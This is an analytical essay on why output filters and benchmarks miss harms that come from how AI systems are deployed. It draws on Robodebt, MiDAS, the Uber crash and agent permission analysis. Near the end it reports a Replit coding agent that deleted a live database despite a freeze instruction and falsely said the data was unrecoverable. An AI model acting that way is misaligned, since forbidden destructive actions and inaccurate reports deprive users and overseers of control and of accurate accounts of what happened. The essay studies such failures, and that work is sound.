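# Why output-level oversight misses harms that arise from where and how an AI system is deployed

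## What do output-level oversight and deployment-level review each examine?

Output-level oversight is any check that judges a single output of an AI system, alone or together with its input. Examples are a program that blocks a dangerous answer, a test that scores answers, and a person who approves a single case. Deployment-level review examines a whole deployment, before or during use, for ways it could cause harm. A deployment is a model together with its tools, permissions, interface, users, operators and the organisation that acts on its outputs. If a hospital puts a language model behind a chat window for its nurses and a pharmacy chain lets the same model refill prescriptions, those are two separate deployments.

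### Checks on single outputs

A content filter is a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Because every safeguard has gaps, they suggest combining a model trained for safety with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Together these layers stop more bad text than any one of them, but they all work from the text, which rarely shows who will read an answer or what a connected program will do with it. Some developers also monitor users' interactions for signs of malicious use, which covers more than a single output but still only what people typed and what they got back.

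A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. TruthfulQA, for example, scores whether answers are true, and IFEval scores whether they follow instructions. The result describes the model under test conditions, even when the test questions are realistic. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that WildBench grades one response at a time against a checklist, although it draws its tasks from more than a million logged conversations between real people and chatbots. The score does not take into account what the person went on to do with the response.

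Red-teaming is an organised attempt to find out how something could fail. For language models, it usually means that testers type prompts to draw out wrong or harmful answers. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think this has narrowed a practice that used to question whole plans. Their version starts before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continues until the system is retired. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) adds that red teams often concentrate on the model and ignore easier ways to reach the same end. Red-teaming can therefore be output-level oversight, if testers look for prompts that produce bad answers, or deployment-level review, if they look for ways the whole arrangement could fail.

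In per-case human approval, a person reviews each output before it takes effect, as when a doctor accepts or rejects a suggested dose. The doctor may have information about the patient that no filter could have. But the doctor judges each case with the time and information that the job allows, and does not see cases the system never raised. How useful this approval is depends on these conditions, which are part of the deployment.

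### What a review of the deployment looks at

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a change in how engineers think about safety. Traditional safety analysis looked for failures and assumed that a machine working as intended was safe. As cars and aircraft became more autonomous, engineers began to ask openly whether a system is safe even when it works as designed. Checking for faulty outputs cannot answer that question, because an unsafe system may not produce any.

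Their example is one humanoid robot used in two workplaces. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the important controls are limits on force and dependable control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Identifying these controls requires examining the workplace as well as the robot.

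Deployment reviewers look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm, whether or not they already have. Before any bad output appears, reviewers can check which permissions the system has, what other software does with its answers without human approval, who receives alerts overnight, and whether that person can act on them.

A deployment-level review covers only one deployment and becomes outdated when that deployment changes, whereas the same benchmark score accompanies a model to every customer. Reviewers also need access to the design, which outsiders often lack. McDermid and colleagues report that analysing a component once for all its possible uses is difficult in practice, although a standard for car electronics allows it. For example, a car's electric motor might sit at each wheel or on the rear axle, and covering every possible layout was more complex than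 analysing an actual design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a single analysis covering all of them would probably be even harder.

### One model in two deployments

Vishwarupe and colleagues express the dependence on surroundings as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system. M is the model's weights, the numbers set in training. S is the scaffolding, the software around the model: its instructions, memory, document retrieval, interface and tools. C is the context, including the users, the task and who oversees the work.

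They illustrate it with two imaginary deployments of a model that advises clinicians, both using identical weights. Deployment A passes each question straight to the model and returns the first response. Deployment B makes the model collect the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks about a drug interaction, Deployment A answers the question as put, while Deployment B points out what information is missing and makes no recommendation until it has it.

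The two behaviours can be written as f(M, S₁, C) and f(M, S₂, C). They differ although M is the same, so no rule that takes only M as input can give the right answer for both. Statisticians call a quantity like this non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits more than one value and more evidence of the same kind would not show which is correct. A test of the model supports a conclusion about the deployment only if S and C are fixed or make no difference, and Vishwarupe and colleagues say that neither is usually true in real deployments.

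The function f has no stated form, so this is more notation than theory. The argument proves that scaffolding can matter, but not how much. A small experiment in the same paper measures the effect. The researchers gave three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout) the same 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four different sets of standing instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Two coders scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on several qualities, without knowing which instructions had been used. One set of instructions told the model to state its assumptions and offer ways of checking the answer. On prompts that left out needed details, these instructions raised Claude's score for helping users verify an answer from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 with or without them.

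So M and S interact. A safeguard in the scaffolding may work well with one model and do nothing with another, so a company that swaps the model has to test the combination again. The experiment is limited because it varied only the instructions, not the tools or memory, and scored how the models wrote without involving users who could be harmed.

Context affects what a system does, and it also affects what happens as a result, which the formula omits. The same answer, for example, may inform a specialist and mislead a patient. A filter inside a live deployment picks up some of the effects of scaffolding because it processes the complete system's answers, but it receives no information about what those answers lead to.

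Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evidence about alignment (roughly, whether a system does what people want) into four levels and ask researchers to state which level of evidence supports a claim.

| Level of evidence | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Properties that training produced, such as the weights | Everything around the model |
| Response | Outputs under fixed inputs: truthfulness, compliance with instructions, which of two answers people prefer | Changes in scaffolding; most of what happens over a longer exchange |
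| Interaction | Conduct over several turns: asking for missing details, repairing misunderstandings, helping the user check an answer | The workplace, its rules and who answers for mistakes |
| Deployment | The system inside a workflow, under policies, oversight and organisational constraints | Other deployments of the same model |

Filters, benchmarks and most red-teaming provide evidence about individual responses. Per-case approval happens inside a deployment, but the reviewer still judges one response at a time.

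### Where the distinction comes from

The idea is older than modern AI. McDermid and colleagues date safety engineering to around 1950, when it developed in response to the risks of space flight and some military technology. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of the field's leading figures, separates safety from reliability. In *Safety-III*, she writes that firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is both reliable and safe. In a crowded mall, the gun is just as reliable but no longer safe. Safety in this tradition is an emergent property that arises from how the parts of a system interact, so inspecting the parts one by one will miss it.

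Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, made a similar argument about machine learning. They argued that nearly all research on fair algorithms drew the boundary of the system around the model, its inputs and its outputs, a mistake they call the framing trap. One of their examples is a score that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The developer may guarantee that, at certain thresholds for low and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But the score goes to a judge as a recommendation. Some judges follow it too readily (automation bias), some ignore it, and some depart from it more often for one group than for another. Any departure from the recommendations can void the guarantee, even though every score is what the developer promised.

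*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) draws on both Leveson and Selbst for a scheme with three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical components, and includes filters and most adversarial testing. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economy and natural environment around it. For misinformation, a capability test can show how often a system produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how the product labels its content, and whether public trust suffers depends on factors such as the state of fact-checking institutions. When Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of, up to October 2023, most were in the capability layer and few in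 the other two.

The layers do not exactly match the division between output-level oversight and deployment-level review. Systemic impact extends well beyond any single deployment, so a reviewer at one hospital could not measure it.

### Three sources of deployment harm

Deployment harm is harm that someone could have prevented by changing the deployment without changing the model. It has three main sources.

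Integration choices are decisions about what a system is connected to and what its outputs can trigger without further approval. For example, the same sentence from a model could be a draft refund for a clerk or could issue the refund directly, depending on these choices.

Workflow placement covers where in people's work an output arrives, who receives it, and what they are expected and able to do with it. Problems with workflow placement include what Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap, the failure to foresee how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. For example, a judge who sees a risk score before every decision may come to defer to it or resent it.

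The population served is the group of people who use the system or on whom an organisation uses it, and they may differ from the people in its tests. Selbst and colleagues describe a closely related problem, the portability trap, in which designers move a tool from one social setting to another where it misleads. They note that even two court districts can differ enough to cause this.

None of their traps closely matches integration choices, which is understandable because a person always stood between the score and the decision in their main example. Many newer systems can act through tools, and for those systems the connection to the tools is also something to review.

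### Which cases count

A harmful event counts as a clear case of deployment harm if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Would a competent reviewer who saw only the input and the output have passed it?
2. Would the same output have been harmless in another deployment?
3. Did a change to the deployment alone prevent the harm, or could it have?

Suppose the patient in Deployment A has an allergy nobody mentioned. The model answers correctly about the two drugs in the question, and the patient reacts badly to one of them. A reviewer who saw only the question and the answer would have approved it. The same answer would have done no harm if given to a pharmacist with the patient's records open. Deployment B, which uses the same model, would have asked about allergies first.

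The first question distinguishes cases better than the other two, which are easy to satisfy. Instructions for making a bomb harm nobody unless they reach someone, and switching a system off is a change to the deployment that prevents almost any harm. The first question is vulnerable to hindsight, because after an accident people may be tempted to say that a competent reviewer would have noticed the problem.

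Many real cases are mixed, in that an output was faulty and the deployment turned the fault into an injury. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is a well-documented example from before modern AI. Patients in Tyler, Texas, died after overdoses that involved a software error. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that an earlier machine, the Therac-20, contained the same error, but its hardware interlocks, which physically block an unsafe beam, limited the consequences. The answer to the second and third questions is therefore yes, but the answer to the first is no, since anyone who compared the prescribed dose with the dose the machine was about to deliver would have stopped the treatment. Leveson and Turner criticise earlier accounts for blaming only the software error, but an account that blamed only the lack of interlocks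 would also be incomplete.

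## Why can every output pass its check while the system does harm?

Whether an output does harm depends partly on facts that are not in the output. Let x be a system's input and y its output. An output-level check is a function g(x, y) that returns "pass" or "block". Harm also depends on z, the circumstances of the person affected, and on a, the action that a person or program takes next. Write it as h(x, y, z, a), which equals 1 if someone is harmed and 0 otherwise.

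Two cases can have the same x and the same y even though only one ends in harm. The check receives identical information in both cases, so it returns the same result and must either let the harmful case through or block the harmless one. Randomizing the check does not help. If it passes such outputs with probability p, it is wrong about the harmful case with probability p and about the harmless case with probability 1 − p, and these always add up to 1. A bigger model or more training data would not help either, because nothing in x or y distinguishes the two cases.

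Existing filters work this way. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) groups safety checks by the text they judge. Some judge the user's prompt before the model answers, some judge the prompt and a partial answer while the model is still writing, and others run once the answer is complete. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a current filter that rates the user's request and the model's response as safe or unsafe.

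*Owner-Harm* (2026) makes nearly the same argument about AI agents, which are programs that act on an owner's behalf. Whether forwarding an email to a particular address is harmful depends on whether the owner trusts that address, but the text of the action is the same either way. The paper concludes that a classifier with no information about the owner must miss some harms. This is slightly too strong, because a classifier that blocked every action would miss none, though it would be useless.

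### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot, in the same words, how to lose weight quickly. All of them get the same answer, a strict diet that most adults can follow safely for a few weeks. Suppose also that the advice would harm the 2% of them who have an eating disorder.

If the check passes the answer, 200 people receive harmful advice, and if it blocks the answer, 9,800 people who would have been fine get a refusal. A check that passes everything is right 98% of the time, so you wouldn't detect the problem from its high accuracy score. Blocking is better only if one harmful answer is worse than 49 needless refusals (9,800 / 200).

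The developer could also look for a different answer, such as gentler advice with a warning. If the new answer is safe and useful for all 10,000 people, the problem is gone. The argument applies only where people need different answers, or where the same answer leads to different actions.

### Five blind spots

The person's circumstances are one of five things that a check on single outputs cannot take into account.

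Output checks can also miss harm from the actions a system takes. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine a company that offers its employees a mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One program retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The model then writes a supportive reply, but the employee's moment of stress ends up in a formal report. A filter would have no reason to block the reply, even though the report could hurt the employee.

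A pattern across cases can be harmful even when each case looks reasonable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, describes a model that helped decide which patients got extra care. The model measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past care. Because of inequalities in American society, Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A reviewer who compared one patient's score with that patient's bills would have found nothing wrong. The error appears only when someone compares equally ill patients across racial groups.

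A check on a single message also misses the sequence of messages over time. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper about another filter, examines apparent mistakes on five safety benchmarks. One benchmark labels the prompt "Yes, that is the one" unsafe. The prompt may well have come from a dangerous conversation, but nobody could tell that from the sentence alone.

Lastly, a check cannot cover an output that the system never produced. If a program fails to warn a doctor about a sick patient, there is no warning to inspect.

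### How base rates change the value of an alert

Missing outputs and differences between groups of patients both matter for medical alerts. Suppose a hospital uses software that raises an alert when a patient's records suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that it raises an alert for 60% of the patients who are ill. Its specificity is 94%, meaning that it stays silent for 94% of those who are not. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, also depends on the base rate, the share of patients who are ill:

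PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose one hospital has a base rate of 7% and another has 2%. Each screens 1,000 patients a day, and its team can examine only 50 alerts a day. The figures below are rounded and assume the team picks alerts at random.

| Per 1,000 patients | 7% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 70 | 20 |
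| Correct alerts | 42 | 12 |
| False alerts | 56 | 59 |
| Positive predictive value | 43% | 17% |
| Ill patients the team finds in 50 alerts | 21 | 8 |
| Ill patients the team misses | 49 | 12 |

The software is equally accurate in both hospitals, but an alert in the second is correct only about one time in six. Staff there would have good reason to take alerts less seriously. This example leaves out that sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals.

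Of the 49 patients missed in the first hospital, 28 never triggered an alert, so inspecting single alerts, however carefully, would not find them. The other 21 did trigger one, but the team ran out of time, which is a problem of staffing and workflow. If the team could rank the alerts perfectly, with the correct ones first, all 42 correct alerts would fit within the 50 that it has time for.

### Safe parts that are unsafe together

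A related argument concerns a system's parts rather than its outputs. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, so approving every part is not enough to approve the whole.

The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f, and one rule: anything with both u₁ and u₂ can also reach f.

- Part A has only u₁. The rule also requires u₂, so A can reach nothing beyond {u₁} and is safe.
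- Part B has only u₂. The rule also requires u₁, so B can reach nothing beyond {u₂} and is safe.
- A and B together have {u₁, u₂}. The rule now applies, so they can reach {u₁, u₂, f}, which includes the forbidden result.

In a hospital, u₁ might be access to patient records, u₂ the ability to email outsiders, and f the release of records to outsiders. An assistant that can read records but not send email cannot release them, and neither can one that can send email but not read records. Connecting the two creates the hazard, even though neither assistant has changed.

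The problem arises because the rule requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, A and B together could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone, so checking each separately would be enough.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known of the same effect, and security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions combine into dangerous ones. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents. It also finds that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent tasks from two public benchmarks contain a step that needs several things at once. Most such steps are probably harmless. Booking a trip, for example, may require both a price and a visa check. Spera does not present the figure as evidence of accidents.

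In the model, removing a capability from a safe system always leaves it safe. But real systems contain safeguards, such as the interlocks on the Therac-20, and removing one can make a safe system dangerous. The theorem shows that approving parts separately does not guarantee that the whole system is safe, but the model covers only some of the ways in which parts interact.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that exchange messages: no list of approved agents can exist such that a pair is safe exactly when both are on the list.

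### Accidents in which no part fails

Physical machines can also cause accidents without any part failing. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines a failure as a part's inability to do what its requirements specify. She distinguishes component failure accidents, which happen because a part breaks, from component interaction accidents, in which every part may meet its requirements and the fault lies in how the designers put the parts together.

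Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced stray signals, as expected. The engineers who wrote the software had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

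Leveson also explains that it is reasonable to study a system one part at a time only when separating the parts does not distort the property of interest and the interactions between them are simple and fully known. Engineers can meet these conditions in some machines, but this is harder when a language model has access to email, databases and other software, because its designers cannot list in advance everything it might do with them.

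Kroll and colleagues apply this view of safety to AI, using the Boeing 737 MAX as one of their cases. Boeing had put larger engines on an older design, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to Communications of the ACM, Boeing added software called MCAS, adapted from another aircraft, to push the nose down and make the plane handle like the earlier model. Kroll and colleagues say Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the system worked differently in the 737 MAX, and nobody told the pilots about key differences. Two crashes followed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and regulators grounded the fleet for more than a year.

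A sensor that measures the angle of the wing against the oncoming air did fail, so this was not a pure case of an accident without failure. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* attributes the accidents to flawed requirements, which the software followed and which led it to push the nose fully down after the sensor failed. Fierce Electronics, in *Killer software: 4 lessons from deadly 737 MAX crashes*, adds that MCAS relied on one sensor and did not compare it with the one on the other side of the aircraft. In the second crash, the reading jumped from 12 to 70 degrees in less than a second. An engineer who saw only the 70-degree reading and the command to lower the nose might have approved the command, since it followed from the reading, but one who also saw the jump or the other sensor's reading would have had reason to reject it.

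Boeing's evidence is the closest parallel with AI. The system's good record in the tanker showed only how it worked in the tanker, just as a benchmark score shows only how a model performs on the benchmark. Kroll and colleagues see the same mistake when developers treat benchmark results as proof of safety, or leave safety to filters. They chose their cases because they were disasters. The cases show convincingly that safe parts can make an unsafe system, but they can't show how often this happens without a comparison with similar organisations that had no accident.

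The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly linked. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy (adding backup parts and protective devices). They accept that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to a Michigan nuclear reactor for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove a hazard altogether or loosen the links between parts. They do not have to foresee every cause of an accident; lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

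A second output filter is also a form of redundancy, but if it receives the same x and y as the first, it cannot resolve the choice about the 10,000 dieters either.

### Would more context solve the problem?

If g(x, y) fails because it lacks z and a, engineers could give the checker that information by building g(x, y, z, a) instead.

There is good evidence that checking answers against the user's circumstances reveals risks that checking the answers alone misses. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored answers from real conversations in four countries in the Global South, once in isolation and once against a profile of the user's lasting health information, such as chronic conditions and medications, drawn from earlier conversations. With the profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk was 1.35 to 1.64 times as large. Of the 1,757 conversations that had received the top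 safety score in isolation, 11.4% moved into the high-risk band. Only 5.6% to 9.9% of the conversations first rated high-risk were rated low-risk with the profile. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports a similar drop in safety scores for highly vulnerable users.

Both studies used ratings of risk and did not count injuries. The conversations in the first study were riskier than average even before the researchers added the profiles, so the ratios may differ for other users. Still, a change this large means that checks without context miss a lot of risk.

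The information will rarely be perfect. Suppose the checker in the dieting example infers eating disorders from old conversations, with the same 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity as the hospital alert. It would block the answer for 120 of the 200 people at risk, and the other 80 would still receive harmful advice. It would also refuse 588 of the other 9,800 people because it wrongly inferred that they had an eating disorder. That is much better than harming all 200 or refusing all 9,800, so the objection is strong here. But the company must store and search the health history of all 10,000 people to protect 120 of them. Stored profiles can also leak, and new users don't have one.

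The chatbot could learn z more simply by asking users about eating disorders before it gives diet advice, much as the clinical assistant in Deployment B asks about allergies. Some users will not answer truthfully, but nobody has to search their old conversations. Adding the question changes the deployment, which a filter that only passes or blocks finished answers could not do.

The five blind spots respond differently to more context:

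| Blind spot | Does more context cure it? | What the cure requires | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's circumstances | Largely, if the information is accurate | Personal history, or questions to the user | High for stored history, lower for questions |
| The action taken | Yes, if software takes the action; only partly if a person does | A record of connections and permissions | Usually low |
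| The sequence over time | Partly, within one stored history | Past conversations and actions | Grows with the length of the record |
| The pattern across cases | No | Statistics over many cases | High if they require data such as race |
| The output never produced | No | Follow-up of cases with no output | Moderate, since someone must open more records |

The action taken requires the least work to deal with. *Owner-Harm* lists three things a checker would need to know about an agent's owner: which data belong to the owner, whom the owner trusts with them, and which actions the owner has approved in advance. Little of this is sensitive, but someone has to work it out for each deployment and keep it up to date. That work is already part of a deployment-level review. When a person acts on an output, the checker can only predict what that person will do.

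Detecting missing outputs or patterns across cases takes statistics, however much the checker knows about each case. In the health cost example, a checker with a fuller medical record might notice that one patient's score was too low. But to discover that scores were too low for Black patients as a group, someone has to compare many patients and know their race.

Missing outputs pose a different problem because nothing prompts a check. The hospital has to examine some of the patients who triggered no alert, or find out later what happened to them. At a base rate of 7%, about 902 of the 1,000 patients trigger no alert and 28 of those are ill, so staff would have to examine about 32 to find one missed case. At 2%, they would have to examine about 116. A hospital could not do this every day, but it could occasionally examine a random sample to estimate how many ill patients the software misses.

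*Opir* (2026), which presents another filter for prompts and responses, cautions against using it as a substitute for policy design, logging, appeals, human review or monitoring for abuse. Reviewers can use logs to compare many cases, and people whom the system wrongly refused can appeal. But neither logs nor appeals will reveal harm to a patient who never triggered an alert, unless someone later checks what happened to that patient.

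## What goes wrong when an output is connected directly to an action?

A person who receives an output can ignore it, question it or look for more evidence. If the output goes straight into a debt notice or a database, the people who designed the connection have decided in advance what every output will do, including the wrong ones. Connections like this contributed to harm at two welfare agencies, on a public road and in a software project.

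### Robodebt

Australians on welfare had to report their income every fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, published by Information Age, the system took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the two differed, it automatically raised a debt.

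Suppose a student earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then claims benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over the year, the earnings come to $1,000 a fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The tax record, the student's reports and the division are all correct, but the student owes nothing. An Austaxpolicy article by an expert who wrote a report on the scheme explains that averaging suits people with steady earnings and is especially unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

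The missing safeguard was evidence, such as payslips, of what people had earned in the fortnights in question. The department's use of averaging was unlawful, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that it did not produce accurate results. *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, in Mortgage Business, reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Some took out loans or drew on their retirement savings to pay. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019.

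Whether a competent reviewer who saw only Robodebt's input and output would have approved the output depends on which output is meant. The system was correct that the figures didn't match, but it didn't follow that the person owed money, and a careful reviewer would have asked for payslips. If the output is the mismatch, Robodebt is a clear case of deployment harm, because the same mismatch would have done no damage if it had only prompted an officer to make enquiries.

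In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Human review is only part of the remedy, because an officer who approved each debt after looking at the same two figures would have had no more evidence than the computer used.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with harsher penalties. Its system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, sets out how a case could run from suspicion to punishment without any human decision:

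1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with people's claims and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper.
3. It applied "logic trees", which are fixed if-then rules. Silence counted as intentional fraud. So did certain multiple-choice answers, even from claimants who denied any intent.
4. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the sum.
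5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it had tax refunds seized, and the agency could then take part of the person's wages.

MiDAS could not assess whether someone had meant to deceive the agency. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency automated the decisions. Even the recommended design favoured the computer's answer, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The agency also introduced a questionnaire that, unlike the old one, did not warn people that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

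The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), counted roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. One of them, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Another, Grant Bauserman, protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway, as the Michigan Supreme Court recounts in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Three months later, the agency declared its finding void, and it then returned his money.

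In MiDAS, unlike Robodebt, much of the output was plainly wrong. Dale (2023), the agency's director, cites a 93% error rate in its fraud findings. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that one reason was a fault in importing data, which meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed. A competent reviewer who saw an unanswered questionnaire and a finding of intentional fraud would have rejected the finding. MiDAS is therefore a mixed case, in which the rules produced false accusations and the direct connection between outputs and actions turned them into seized wages.

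Staff involvement did not solve the problem. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases that involved staff and overturned 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, the same error as in Robodebt. The court record may partly explain this, since it shows that staff could make fraud findings from the same logic trees as the computer. The 47.5% is well below 93%, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped.

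The director had the automatic fraud findings switched off around August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. In 2022, the state spent $20 million to settle a class action, according to Bridge Michigan.

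### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In this case the designers had cut connections that could have saved her. The NTSB, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds. (The NTSB is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

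The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It did not identify an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

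Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. By then it wouldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

Uber had also removed two safeguards. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had also cut the number of human operators per car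 from two to one. The operator in this car was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and monitored operators' attention in real time. It made Volvo's braking available during automated driving, let its own software brake hard to soften a crash, and changed that software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

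This is another mixed case. Anyone who compared the label "vehicle" with the scene would have rejected it. But the software's last assessment, that a collision was imminent, was correct, and the design prevented it from triggering the brakes.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent deleted a live database after he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,100 companies. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by returning the project to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. No official inquiry followed,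 so this account rests on public statements by Lemkin and Replit.

The output was wrong here too, and a reviewer who saw the command beside Lemkin's instruction would have blocked it. But the same command would have done almost no harm on a test copy of the data. The freeze was only written in the agent's instructions, and the agent still had permission to delete live data.

### What decides the cost of an error

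Two Federal Reserve researchers, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loan losses:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

An action's blast radius is how much it can affect, such as how many accounts or records. It depends largely on what the system has permission to do.

The probability depends on volume. If each step has a chance h of going wrong, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.1%, that is about 1% over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000. (Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling T more than doubles the risk when h is small, but their formula gives slightly less than double.)

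Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance that someone catches the error in time and can undo it. That chance is lower when the action happens quickly or is hard to reverse.

| Case | Authority | Speed | Volume | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Raise a debt | Automatic once the figures differed | More than 400,000 people | Money can go back; distress remains |
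| MiDAS | Find fraud, seize refunds | Some findings took seconds, at night | About 40,000 people | Money can go back, sometimes after a bankruptcy |
| Uber test car | Drive, with limits on emergency braking | 1.2 seconds from recognition to impact | One crash | None |
| Replit agent | Delete live data | No pause for approval | One database | Restored from an earlier state |

Multiplying average values gives too low an answer if the factors rise together. Nagaraj and Lee have in mind attackers, who can provoke a harmful action, hide it and widen its reach at once. The MiDAS case shows that the factors can also rise together without an attacker. Kristen Mendyk had moved house, and the agency sent both its questionnaire and its fraud findings to her old address. She said she never received the questionnaire, and her silence led to the findings. She did not know about the findings either, so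 she could not appeal. The agency collected $5,983.71 from her between May 2014 and July 2016. The outdated address made the error both more likely and harder to correct.

### Reviewing, undoing or withholding

Designers can reduce the cost of an error by having someone review actions, by making actions reversible, or by withholding the permission.

Review helps if the reviewer has enough time, the power to stop the action, and information that the system lacks. Michigan's staff often lacked that information because they applied the same rules to the same averaged wages as the system. Uber's operator had a clear view of the woman for more than five seconds and could have braked, but the design depended on the operator watching the road throughout a long, mostly uneventful drive.

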